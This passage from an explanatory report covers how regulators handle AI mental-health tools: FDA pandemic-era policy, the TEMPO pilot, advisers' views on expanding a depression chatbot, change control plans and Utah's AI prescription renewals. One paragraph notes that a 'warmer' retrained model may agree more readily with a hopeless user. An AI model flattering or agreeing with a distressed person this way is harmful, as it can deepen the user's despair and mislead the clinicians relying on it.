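The policy made products available quickly but was a poor way to learn about them. The conditions described in the two summaries did not include measuring patients' outcomes, and without registration the FDA had no complete list of what was on sale. Derrick Hull's point that no major adverse events followed is therefore weak evidence of safety. Covington also noted that the FDA had not explained what would happen to new products when the emergency ended. A company could gain thousands of patients and then have to end their access or prepare an application in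 a hurry. Any temporary release needs an end date and a plan for people still using the product then.

According to Moen, the FDA announced its TEMPO pilot for digital health devices in December 2025, together with a payment experiment at the agency that runs Medicare, and began inviting companies to express interest in January 2026. Depression and anxiety make up one of the pilot's four areas. A company can take part only if it intends its device for use alongside outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises. The homework coach might fit, but the chatbot for untreated depression would not. Linking the pilot to payment also addresses a problem that Woebot and Pear Therapeutics faced, since a company that gathers evidence needs some prospect of income.

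In England, NICE's 2025 decision on Limbic Access and Wysa's referral assistant avoided the main faults of the pandemic policy by giving the companies three years to show that their tools should stay in use. The same arrangement would be much harder to justify for a digital therapy that people use by themselves, because three years is a long time to wait for proof that a treatment works.

### How the FDA's advisers judged a growing product

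In most of the precedents, the product keeps the same task while oversight loosens. In November 2025, the FDA asked its advisers what should happen when a company also wants new users and new claims. The agency described a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults aged 22 or over for use at home. The patient in its example had major depression and had repeatedly refused therapy, but was willing to try software.

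The advisers saw benefits in this first version, including earlier access to help, especially in rural areas, but they expected a lot from the prescribing clinician. According to the FDA, the clinician should first assess the patient thoroughly and look for physical causes of the symptoms, such as a metabolic condition or substance use. The clinician and patient should also agree on a plan in case the symptoms got worse. The app could have a button that reaches help with a single tap, and reminders of what it was for and how long to use it. The prescriber would receive information about the patient's use.

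The FDA then asked about three expansions and, separately, about younger patients:

| Change | Why the risk rises | What the advisers wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Sale without a prescription to people already diagnosed with depression | No prescriber checks whether the product suits the user, and other people could use it | Use only for mild depression, evidence as strong as for supervised use, reliable checks of diagnosis and identity, clear escalation, and long-term safety data |
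| Diagnosis and treatment of depression without a clinician | The software has to rule out other illnesses, judge severity and detect suicidal thoughts | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, validated ways to rule out other conditions, extensive randomised trials, and a way to stop or escalate when the software is uncertain |
| Diagnosis and treatment of several conditions related to sadness | The software has more conditions to confuse or miss | A very high standard of evidence, several layers of assessment, validated biological or behavioural markers, years of research, and monitoring in real use |
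| Prescription to people aged 21 or under | Their brains are still developing, they vary in maturity, and heavy screen use can harm them | Large paediatric trials led by specialists, a design for each age group, limits on use, and continuous clinician oversight |

The advisers considered all three expansions for adults significantly riskier than the prescription version, and the one covering several conditions the riskiest. They were also asked about the prescription version for young people, and even for that they wanted much stronger evidence than for adults. They were very uncomfortable with any product that young people could buy without a prescription or that would treat them autonomously.

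Each expansion for adults removes something a clinician had provided, and the developer has to replace it. The prescriber confirms the diagnosis, so a version sold without a prescription needs another way to check it. The prescriber also rules out a thyroid problem, which conversation can't do without a blood test. A developer considering a higher tier can list everything the clinician does now and what will replace it, and an item with no replacement is a reason to wait.

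Evidence that supports one step often doesn't support the next. A trial in adults with confirmed depression may show that the chatbot treats depression, but not that it can recognise it, because everyone in the trial already had it.

The advisers did not specify how closely a tool should agree with clinicians' diagnoses, or how long a period "long-term" safety data should cover. They also thought that the AI of the time could not reliably detect suicidality or rule out other illnesses. A developer with a newer model could try to show that its product can, but it would need results from testing the finished product on people without giving the software their diagnoses.

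### Changes that a company can plan in advance

Under a predetermined change control plan, a company can get some updates to an AI device authorised in advance, so those updates don't need a new decision. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in August 2025. As Moen points out, the guidance covers how a company may update a device, not whether the FDA should authorise it initially.

Guerrieri told the advisers that a plan has three parts:

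- The description of modifications lists the specific changes and the performance the company expects afterwards.
- The modification protocol explains how the company will develop, test and introduce them.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together, and explains how the testing controls those risks.

The journal's suicide detector would fit this format well because the possible results of retraining it are narrow enough to describe beforehand. The company might plan to retrain it on newly labelled entries to raise its sensitivity from 0.92 to at least 0.95 while keeping its specificity above 0.85. It would test each new version on a fixed set of entries not used in training, and keep the old version if the new one fell short.

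All three parts of the plan are hard to write for the part of the journal that writes comments. "Warmer replies" is too vague a specification, because a warmer model may also agree more readily with a user who feels hopeless. The protocol can test only a sample of the possible conversations. Changes can also interact. Adding a memory of past entries and making the tone friendlier might each seem harmless, but together they could turn a journal into a companion.

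A company that rents its model from a larger developer has even less control. The developer may change or withdraw the model on its own schedule, and the company may not know what changed. The company should ask for a fixed version and advance notice of when that version will be retired, and leave enough time to repeat its tests.

Guerrieri raised further questions about generative products that the advisers' meeting did not settle. A company that updates its product automatically has to keep the labelling accurate, tell users what has changed, and decide whom to notify if the product stops working as intended. The last question is urgent for a mental-health tool, because if an update makes the journal worse at recognising suicidal entries, the company needs a way to reach the people most affected, who may have written to it that week.

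A wellness product doesn't need the FDA's permission to change, but its developer can write the same kind of plan. For the journal, the plan could allow updated crisis numbers, new clinician-approved exercises, and improvements to the detector within set limits. If the underlying model is replaced, the journal should at least return to a stage where a clinician reads every comment.

The plan should not cover new claims, new groups of users or greater autonomy. If the developer wanted to offer the journal to teenagers, advertise that it reduces anxiety or end the clinician's review, it would have to describe the use again, place it in a tier and check the law. Otherwise, small expansions can add up to a large change that no one decided on. Michelle Mello, a health-law professor at Stanford, considers most of the medicines in Doctronic's pilot low-risk, but warns in Stanford Law School's *Utah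 is experimenting with a new role for AI* that approving one use of AI in healthcare can quickly lead to a much larger role than anyone had envisioned. Utah approved psychiatric renewals by Legion within about three months of Doctronic's first renewals, before Doctronic had left its first phase.
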